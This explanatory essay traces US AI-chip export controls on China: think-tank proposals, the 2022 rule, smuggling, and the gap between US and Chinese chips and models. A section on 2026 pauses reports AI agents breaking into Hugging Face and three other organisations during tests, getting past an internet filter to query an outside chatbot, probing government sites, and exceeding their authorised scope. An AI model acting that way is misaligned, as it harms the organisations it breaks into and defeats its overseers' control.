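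They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, a loss of about 30 per cent. Advanced production would suffer more. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, they estimated that China's share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent, a loss of about 93 per cent.

This plan depended on selling China the finished chips. A Chinese company that could buy from Nvidia had no reason to pay for an inferior local product, so Chinese chipmakers would lack customers as well as machines. Khan and Flynn therefore wanted exports for peaceful commercial purposes to continue. A government that refused chips to everyone would also have little left to threaten China with.

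Khan kept to this position in January 2021, just before he joined the government. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), he recommended denying China advanced machines and some of the materials and software needed to use them. He wanted the United States and its allies to "broadly permit" chip sales for civilian use, and warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. He estimated that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese subsidies came to $15 billion a year. On those figures, ending the trade would cost American and allied chipmakers far more revenue than China was giving its own chipmakers.

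The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) took a similar position two months later. Congress had set it up to study how AI could strengthen American security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) cites Khan's paper on technical points about chipmaking machines and recommends that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse to sell China the most advanced ones. For high-end AI chips, it recommends only that companies selling them to China certify that buyers won't use them for human rights abuses, and send the government a list of sales every quarter.

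The commissioners wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips, which is close to the standard Sullivan rejected in September 2022. They also drafted an executive order saying that such policies should slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

| Source | Chipmaking machines for China | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Control | Leave uncontrolled for now |
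| Flynn, February 2020 | Strict controls as a priority | Refuse particular users and uses |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Refuse, starting with lithography machines for 45-nanometre chips and below | Sell for peaceful commercial use |
| Khan, January 2021 | Refuse advanced machines and some materials and software | Sell for peaceful commercial use and monitor the buyers |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Refuse the most advanced lithography machines | Sell, with certificates and quarterly reports |
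| BIS rule, October 2022 | Refuse certain American machines and American help for advanced production | Require a licence for every buyer and refuse most |

The 2022 rule was much stricter on chips than any of these proposals, but in one respect it was milder on machines. Khan and Flynn wanted to stop sales of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, if it could make chips of 45 nanometres or smaller (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). According to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), the rule was meant to stop China's progress in processors at about 16 or 14 nanometres, and it covered only American machines that had no foreign substitute at the time.

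CSET's analysts had asked who would use a chip and what for. According to Rasser and Wolf, the government came to see China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers as a risk in itself, regardless of who used them or why.

CSET's authors had left some room to change their minds. Matheny said chips were not "currently" a good target, and Flynn said "not yet". But Flynn's condition was that controls on machines should come first, and in October 2022 the United States restricted machines and chips on the same day, before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. Khan's 2021 plan also called for civilian sales to continue even if the controls on machines worked.

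Rasser and Wolf also discuss an argument for waiting that fits CSET's earlier position. The computing needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months. If that continued for five years, a leading model would need 64 times as much, and China would have far more to lose if it still imported its chips. They answer that researchers might find ways to train models with fewer chips, and that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. In that case, Washington might never gain the leverage it was waiting for.

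### From the papers to the rule

CSET staff, including Matheny, Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, had joined the Biden administration by 2021, according to a 2025 history of the controls in The Wire China, an American business magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. They worked in the National Security Council and the White House science office. Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI, also joined the administration. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the magazine that CSET and NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in working out possible policies and their likely effects.

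Their first task matched CSET's published advice. As early as the presidential transition, they had instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking machines, and Jake Sullivan backed the work. The plan was then extended to AI chips. The Wire China doesn't report who proposed the extension, which is the most important gap in the evidence, because restricting AI chips departed from CSET's advice.

By Christmas 2021 the plan was far enough along for Sullivan to suggest using its main legal tool, the foreign direct product rule, against Russia as well. The US government used it against Russia immediately after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eight months before applying the rule to AI chips for China.

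Biden approved the controls on China by early 2022. Former officials recall him telling his staff to "use a scalpel" and keep the measures narrow. Four people familiar with his instructions say that for economic and technological competition with China in general, his instruction was to "go for the jugular". The rule that followed was closer to the more aggressive instruction, though the two don't strictly contradict each other, since a narrow measure can still do a lot of damage. An industry analyst told the magazine that the decision not to sell China AI chips at all was one of the biggest surprises.

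Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the controls and credit him with persuading the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. One former Commerce official said he and his colleagues took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Many of these accounts come from anonymous officials, some of whom may want credit for a policy they still believe in. But the officials agree that the White House pushed the controls through, and a later dispute supports this. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip basically equivalent to the A800, according to one person, and the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea.

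Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production, and the timing had little to do with any think tank's programme. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. In August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit. One former official said this made the work more urgent, though the controls weren't a direct response. That month the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and the full rule followed in October.

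### What the Trump administration had already done

Even without effective altruists in the White House, the first Trump administration had shown that Washington was willing to attack a Chinese technology company through its chip supply. Its 2019 action against Huawei did much less damage than officials had promised, because suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States weren't American exports. The administration learned from this failure and closed the gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule. It also restricted sales to SMIC and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

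McGuire says the analysts built on this work. He told The Wire China that NSCAI's researchers realised the United States had a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that it "had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". Khan wrote much the same at the time. One option he gave was to use the foreign direct product rule to control advanced chips made anywhere in the world with American machines or software, and he cited TSMC's compliance in the Huawei case as proof that it would work. He preferred an agreement with allies, and wanted the government to use the rule only in cases of major risk.

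The legal tool came from Trump's Commerce Department. The safety-linked analysts contributed a detailed map of the supply chain and the idea of singling out AI chips because of computing power's role in AI. Khan also proposed vetting large purchases of cloud computing, but the 2022 rule left these largely unrestricted.

The Huawei history does less to explain why the controls expanded from particular companies to a whole country. The Trump administration had granted Huawei and SMIC licences for some older consumer products, whereas the 2022 rule applied to every buyer in China. Someone had to decide that AI chips were important enough to justify that expansion. CSET and NSCAI had spent three years telling Washington how important the chips were, though they recommended a gentler policy. A reader who accepted their account of the technology and saw China as an enemy could reasonably have favoured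 stricter controls than they did.

### Calming or feeding fear of China

People close to effective altruism disagree about CSET's effect on American attitudes. Some remember it as a calming influence whose early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed. They say effective altruists helped with this research because they thought exaggerated fears would encourage an arms race. Others see the export controls as a central example of hawkishness and say their main purpose was to beat China in AI.

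CSET's papers contain evidence for both views. Matheny told the Commerce Department that the democracies' lead in AI was likely to last. Flynn wrote that AI leadership was "America's to lose", and that broad controls on AI software would drive away foreign researchers and damage relations with companies. Someone trying to spread alarm would probably have sounded less relaxed. But each paper also opens with a warning of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lose their lead. A reader could finish them less worried about China's progress but still convinced that the United States had to stay ahead.

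Some of the disagreement is over what counts as hawkish. One participant points out that some supporters liked the controls because they slowed China without doing much to speed up American AI. This is the safety argument described earlier. Its supporters wouldn't see it as joining a race, but Chinese officials, whose country could no longer buy the chips, would have little reason to care about the distinction.

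The think tank CSET probably calmed some exaggerated fears about how quickly China was advancing. It also helped show the government how to slow China down, and its more reassuring research couldn't limit how officials then used that knowledge.

### Money, jobs and motives

Davis and Politico offer good evidence that Open Philanthropy funded CSET, and The Wire China shows that CSET's alumni helped make the rule. Neither fact establishes that those alumni acted because they feared a catastrophe from AI.

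Chhabra's case shows why the difference matters. He worked at CSET, so any list of the network's alumni would include him, but his argument for a larger lead rests on the threat from China's government. CSET, which was funded by safety-minded donors, had hired a China hawk who became a key architect of the controls. McGuire, by contrast, came to the White House from a commission that Congress had created, and didn't need Open Philanthropy's help to get there.

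Khan had closer links to the safety movement. He co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's powers over AI from the Centre for the Governance of AI, at Matheny's old institute in Oxford. *AI Policy Levers* thanks Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. These people evidently knew and helped one another, but they may have had different priorities.

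The best evidence of Khan's motives is in his 2021 paper. In a short proposal on AI governance, he suggests that the United States and its allies monitor sales of advanced AI chips to or within countries of concern. They could then apply narrow controls to developers whose unsafe practices might cause "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". This is a safety advocate's argument, but it takes up only one box in a long paper that is mostly about military power, human rights and secure supplies. The proposal also leaves out American developers, who could start such a race just as easily.

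By the time the rule appeared, Matheny had left the government to run RAND. In October 2023, the month BIS revised the thresholds, he told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny's claim is more direct evidence of influence than Davis has for 2022, because it came from the head of the funded organisation. But he was talking to his own staff, who would have been pleased to hear that their work mattered, and his remark doesn't show how much the analyses affected the controls.

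Safety-linked analysts seem to have affected the target and date of the controls more than the decision to confront China. Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have restricted China's chip industry. The Huawei measures had worked by 2020, Sullivan wanted a bigger lead over China, and both parties in Congress praised the rule. It is less clear that the government would have targeted the chips used to train AI, or done so before ChatGPT drew wide public interest to AI in late 2022.

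The evidence therefore fits a division of labour between analysts and hawks better than it fits Davis's account, with some qualifications. Hawks had already developed the main legal tool. The two groups also overlapped, since some of the people who made the rule were both CSET alumni and hawks. And the White House adopted the analysts' understanding of the supply chain but rejected their advice to keep selling chips.

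Khan himself came to support the stricter policy of denial. In 2021 he had recommended broadly permitting civilian sales, and his published case had rested on keeping China dependent. But in 2025 he told The Wire China that selling China unlimited numbers of a slowed-down version of Nvidia's newest chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". He may have changed his mind because AI had become more powerful, or because working in government had changed what he thought possible.

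### Two texts the groups wrote together

The White House's internal papers on the rule aren't public, so they can't show whether the people who wrote it agreed about the danger. Two publications from early 2025 better show what people from the two groups could say together, but they appeared more than two years after the rule and so can't explain it.

In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the former Trump official Matt Pottinger published "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage" in the *Wall Street Journal*. They predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027, and argued that the first nation to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage. They wanted the incoming administration to make sure that the United States and its allies built them before China did.

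They mainly proposed tightening the chip controls, especially against smuggling and the use of data centres in other countries. In response to the objection that the controls only encouraged Chinese ingenuity, they said that the head of DeepSeek had himself named the shortage of advanced chips as his company's problem. They also welcomed faster construction of American data centres and the removal of burdensome regulations.

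The article puts the hawks' diagnosis first. The danger is that an authoritarian government will lead in AI, and the remedy is for democracies to lead instead. This is close to what Pottinger had written on his own. In a chapter of the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*, Pottinger (2023) described how Xi Jinping wanted China to rely less on imported technology while the world's supply chains came to rely more on China. Xi called this a defence against foreigners who might cut off supplies. Pottinger thought Beijing also used other countries' dependence as a weapon. (Khan and Flynn had recommended much the same strategy to the United States, with the dependence running the other way.)

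Amodei's safety concerns are most visible where he and his co-author ask the government to assess the national security threats that AI systems pose and how someone might use them against Americans. That request covers misuse, but loss of control isn't part of their case. They don't suggest using any of the lead for safety work, though Amodei raised that possibility elsewhere the same year. They also leave out the benefits that his entente strategy would offer rivals for cooperating.

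Such omissions may be innocent. The article was short and addressed to an administration that cared much more about China than about AI safety, so Amodei may have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade it. His company also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Neither proves that he had dropped his other concerns. But the article gives a hawk's reasons for supporting the controls and almost none of a safety advocate's.

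Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went much further towards a shared diagnosis in their March 2025 paper, "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt had chaired NSCAI, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepared data for AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. "Superintelligence Strategy" names three sources of danger: rival states, terrorists and other "rogue actors", and AI systems that nobody controls.

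*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country trying to build superintelligence first would give its rivals two reasons to stop it. If it succeeded, it might be able to dominate them, and if it lost control of the system, they might suffer along with everyone else. Rivals could hack the project or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it could discourage any country from making the attempt.

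This argument is a much better example of frame bridging than the Amodei and Pottinger article, because people on each side can accept it without giving up their original concern. It gives hawks a reason to worry about loss of control, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans. It also gives safety advocates a reason to take rivalry between states seriously, because that rivalry determines how governments will react to a dangerous project.

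The argument applies to American projects as well as Chinese ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that an American "Manhattan Project" to monopolise superintelligence would invite Chinese retaliation and make both countries less safe. This conflicts with Sullivan's wish for as large a lead as possible, because a lead big enough to promise domination would provoke an attack. The Cairo Review essay raised the prospect of attacks on data centres as an objection to racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the same prospect will create stability.

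Their reasons for controlling chips also differ. They compare AI chips with the uranium needed for nuclear weapons and want governments to know where the chips are, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. China would also have an interest in keeping chips from such groups. They also want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply. Their strategy requires tracking chips more carefully than the 2022 rule did, but depends less on keeping China's total as low as possible.

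The authors say much less about racing between American companies, which is dangerous in itself under Karnofsky's caution frame. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development as unrealistic and rely mainly on governments deterring one another. If OpenAI and Google raced each other, Chinese threats might restrain them only once one of their projects looked close to giving the United States a decisive advantage. A company could lose control of a dangerous system before Beijing saw anything to deter.

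## Whether the controls produced a lead, and what it was used for

Safety advocates and hawks both expected the controls to lengthen the American lead over China. By late 2026 the United States was far ahead in chips but only months ahead in AI models. American companies had also paused some of their training by then, but they cited accidents and dangerous capabilities as the reasons, not a comfortable lead over China.

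### The gap in chips

Finer put China's share of AI chip output at 1 to 3 per cent in January 2026, at the House hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. He had helped run the policy he was defending, but independent researchers come to a similar figure. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce about 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

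The two estimates measure slightly different things, because Epoch compares two companies and Finer was describing a country. Adding China's other chip designers to Epoch's comparison would raise China's share, while adding the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would lower it.

Huawei also relies on foreign parts that it may not be able to replace. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest, and Epoch estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

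Outsiders have often misjudged Huawei's production. In 2025 Chris McGuire, who had left government by then, told Schneider in *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips for that year was in the right range. Epoch now puts the 2025 figure at 800,000. If Epoch is right, the department's estimate was too low by a factor of four. Even so, Huawei was far behind Nvidia, which sold 4.5 million better chips that year.

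China also imports chips, so it has more computing power than it makes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a broader estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that figures for Chinese computing capacity are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

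Harithas argued that such totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory. In his CSIS paper, he wrote that China might keep pace with American clusters even as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. Later evidence is less favourable to China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and will have 141,000 by early 2028. The site now has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have bigger clusters that outsiders haven't found. Harithas expected it to hide some of them at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters.

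### The gap in models

Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. On that score, Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

This open-weight lag isn't a measure of China alone, since OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. People often treat it as China's lag because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and individual Chinese models do suggest a similar delay. Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

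The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. This comparison measures Chinese models directly, but it covers only two of them and one kind of skill, and the gap may differ for other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

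The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's figure would give about eight months. But some of that difference may come from how researchers run private tests. To keep their questions secret, they may use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and those companies may not run the models as well as the developers do.

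### Why the gap in models is smaller

The American advantage in computing power should have produced a longer lead. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, according to the customs-based estimate. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so a sevenfold advantage would be worth 10 to 20 months. The lead measured by the tests is roughly half that or less.

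Much of the difference comes from efficiency. Epoch's data include estimates of the computation used to train some of the models, although Epoch labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
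| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used about 86 times as much computation. Kimi K2.5 also beat GPT-4 by 22 points with less than a third of the computation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* attributes DeepSeek's savings to better use of memory and to synthetic data (training material that AI systems produce).

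These figures somewhat overstate the Chinese companies' efficiency, because they leave out the chips used on experiments and failed attempts. McGuire has cited private speculation that DeepSeek's costs were closer to $500 million than to the much lower figure people quoted for its training. Even so, the savings are large enough to create a problem for compute governance. An agreement that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the limit used earlier to illustrate verification, would have allowed Kimi K2.5, which was trained with well under that amount.

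American companies probably also use a larger share of their chips to serve customers than Chinese companies do, which doesn't improve their next model. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to its questions. In the podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby said the first company to teach a model advanced physics may have to pay physicists to write problems and solutions, but a later company can get them from the finished model. His guest, McGuire, said distillation helps with only part of training and doesn't reduce the computing power needed to run a model for users. But he also said that better American models make distillation more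 effective. This is a problem for hawks who expect a lead in self-improving AI to keep growing, because some of each improvement would pass to Chinese developers.

### Chips that reached China anyway

The controls also stopped fewer chips than their supporters intended, and many of the chips that reached China were legal. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024, mostly models it had designed to stay under the thresholds, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000.

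Smugglers supplied a large part of the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. One of its two methods started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, allowed for false accusations and undetected smuggling, and gave about 530,000. The other estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how much each one sold, and gave about 700,000.

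The combined estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers' middle assumption was that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

The biggest alleged scheme involves the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that redirected them to China. Trade figures suggest a route through Malaysia as well. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

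Huawei's own chips contained foreign parts too. Engineers who took apart its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists unresolved screening requirements for overseas chip factories among the remaining gaps in the rules.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal for most of this period. McGuire told Mallaby that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's computers without breaking the law. Mallaby replied that an American company could cut off such a customer only if it knew which of its customers were Chinese.

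Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish the amount and, as far as its author knows, don't report it to the US government either. None of the figures for chips in China include rented computing power, so Chinese developers have more computing power than those figures suggest. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts these rentals, but it came too late to affect the models in these comparisons.

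### How much of the lead the controls explain

Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts. He puts Chinese models three to six months behind and thinks such a short gap "doesn't matter", because a country can gain more by putting AI to work quickly than by having a model that is a few months better. He therefore considers the race close to level for practical purposes.

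Two or three years earlier, the head of a major AI laboratory had told Mallaby that the controls only needed to delay China for three or four years, because self-improving AI would have settled the race by then. Mallaby now thinks this was too simple, because even when AI can write its own code, a law firm that wants to use it still has to get its clients' consent and protect their data.

McGuire thinks the controls are working. He argues that China would already be ahead if it had equally good models and put them to use faster. He also expects the controls to constrain China more each year, as the best models need more chips. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time unless the United States sells it the chips. In his view, no advantage in putting AI to use could make up for an 18- to 24-month gap.

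Mallaby judges the policy mainly by China's models and McGuire mainly by China's chips, so they can agree on most of the numbers. McGuire's forecast hasn't yet come true. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, which is the direction he predicted, but the change is too small to mean much.

No estimate shows what the gap would have been without the controls. McGuire has "no doubt" that China would otherwise have built some of the world's largest AI data centres, and Chinese companies complain that they are short of computing power. But he doesn't say how many months the controls have added to the American lead.

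The closest evidence is a forecast about future sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, if the 660,000 smuggled ones were a third of the total. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the sale would raise China's total from about two million to five million. By Alexander's rule, that would be worth five to ten months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the rule overstates China's present lag.

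The ban on selling AI chips doesn't explain the whole gap in chips either. McGuire told Schneider that in 2019 Huawei designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, at least on paper, and that TSMC made it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, when it made a substantially worse one. This is the clearest evidence that American restrictions held back a Chinese chip company, but Washington imposed those restrictions on Huawei in 2020, two years before the country-wide controls. Limits on lithography machines are also a large part of why SMIC, which now makes Huawei's chips, still lags well behind TSMC.

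The Chinese government has also added to the shortage. After Washington said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Chinese suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80 per cent of domestic demand. So some of the gap in 2026 came from China's choice to accept fewer or worse chips for now in order to build up its industry.

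### Anthropic makes pausing depend on a lead

Safety advocates hoped that a developer with a long enough lead would use part of it to be careful. Anthropic came close to writing this idea into version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. It had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

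The change supports one part of the safety case, since it shows a company treating a lead as a condition for caution. It also means Anthropic may carry on without adequate safeguards when the race is close, and the chip controls can do little to prevent that because its nearest competitors are American. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, differences well within the margins of error. Anthropic wouldn't have had a significant lead even if every Chinese developer had been two years behind.

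### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI took these steps in response to the break-in and didn't present them as a use of its lead over China.

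Another pause in August had a different cause. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of capability. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. This pause is closer to what safety advocates had in mind, because OpenAI was acting on what the model might be able to do. But work that met the controls could continue, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

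Anthropic also paused some of its work after incidents. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

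OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Neither account credits Amodei's public call for a slower pace, made eight days before the chatbot incident.

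OpenAI also gave up a planned product launch because of a model's behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had access to the model, so this decision is better evidence of caution than the pauses that followed break-ins.

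The lead over China may still have made these decisions easier, whether or not the companies said so. A company whose Chinese rivals are at least four months behind can stop for two weeks without much fear that they will overtake it. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped even though their American rivals were much closer, so they evidently didn't need a comfortable lead over everyone. A company whose agents have broken into another organisation also has to worry about lawsuits, customers and Congress, and might well have stopped even with a Chinese competitor only days behind.

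Most of these pauses were also much shorter than the six months of testing in the earlier example of how a country might use its lead. The September pause was open-ended, and OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If the pause lasted for months, it would be a better test of whether OpenAI was willing to fall behind its American competitors, which did not have to stop.

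## Whether the alliance held when interests diverged

OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI. Making every American developer stop and test its models would take a law, and some of the politicians who worry most about China would have to vote for it. That vote would test the alliance between safety advocates and hawks much better than another dispute over chip sales. Between 2024 and the end of 2026, American politicians argued over both chip sales and rules for American developers.

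### California's safety bill

SB 1047 came before California's legislature in 2024. According to Transformer, it was the first American bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before release. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

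Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had made the general argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Anyone who accepts that will consider a rule that slows American companies dangerous in itself. Scott Alexander's cost estimate for such bills suggests that they would have had only a tiny effect on the AI race with China.

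The people who used this argument were mainly investors and technology companies with money at stake. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China and whose head said a patchwork of state AI laws would let China surge ahead. The fight over SB 1047 is therefore good evidence that businesses could use the hawks' diagnosis to oppose a safety law, but much weaker evidence of what the analysts and officials behind the chip controls thought of such laws.

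### The AI Diffusion Framework

The next dispute, in January 2025, was about how widely to restrict chips. Before the Biden administration published its worldwide licensing system, Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to encourage the Commerce Department to go ahead. Semafor reported that Sobolik also backed strict limits, to stop the Communist Party from smuggling or stealing the technology. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China, and Nvidia agreed with them.

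Both sides claimed to be defending America's position against China, but they disagreed about sales to other countries. The framework limited sales even to some NATO members, including Poland and Estonia, so supporters had to believe that the risk of chips being diverted to China mattered more than annoying allies and losing orders.

The framework gave safety advocates no reason to break with the hawks. It controlled model weights, which the chip rules had not, and Sastry and colleagues had suggested that coordination might be easier if fewer countries had large amounts of compute. The opposition to the framework mattered more. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS thought the Trump administration was unlikely to repeal it fully, but four months later Commerce announced that it would not enforce the framework.

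### The case for selling chips

David Sacks defined winning the AI race as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack", with Chinese technology in second place. A company that writes its software for CUDA and trains its engineers to use it has good reason to buy Nvidia's next chip. Each sale also helps pay for American research and denies Huawei revenue it could use to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

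According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in 2025 that protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition only made them stronger abroad. He valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and described it as "effectively closed" to American companies.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked the idea that the race had a finishing line, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he was right, delaying China by a few months would achieve little, while a large share of the world market could be valuable for decades.

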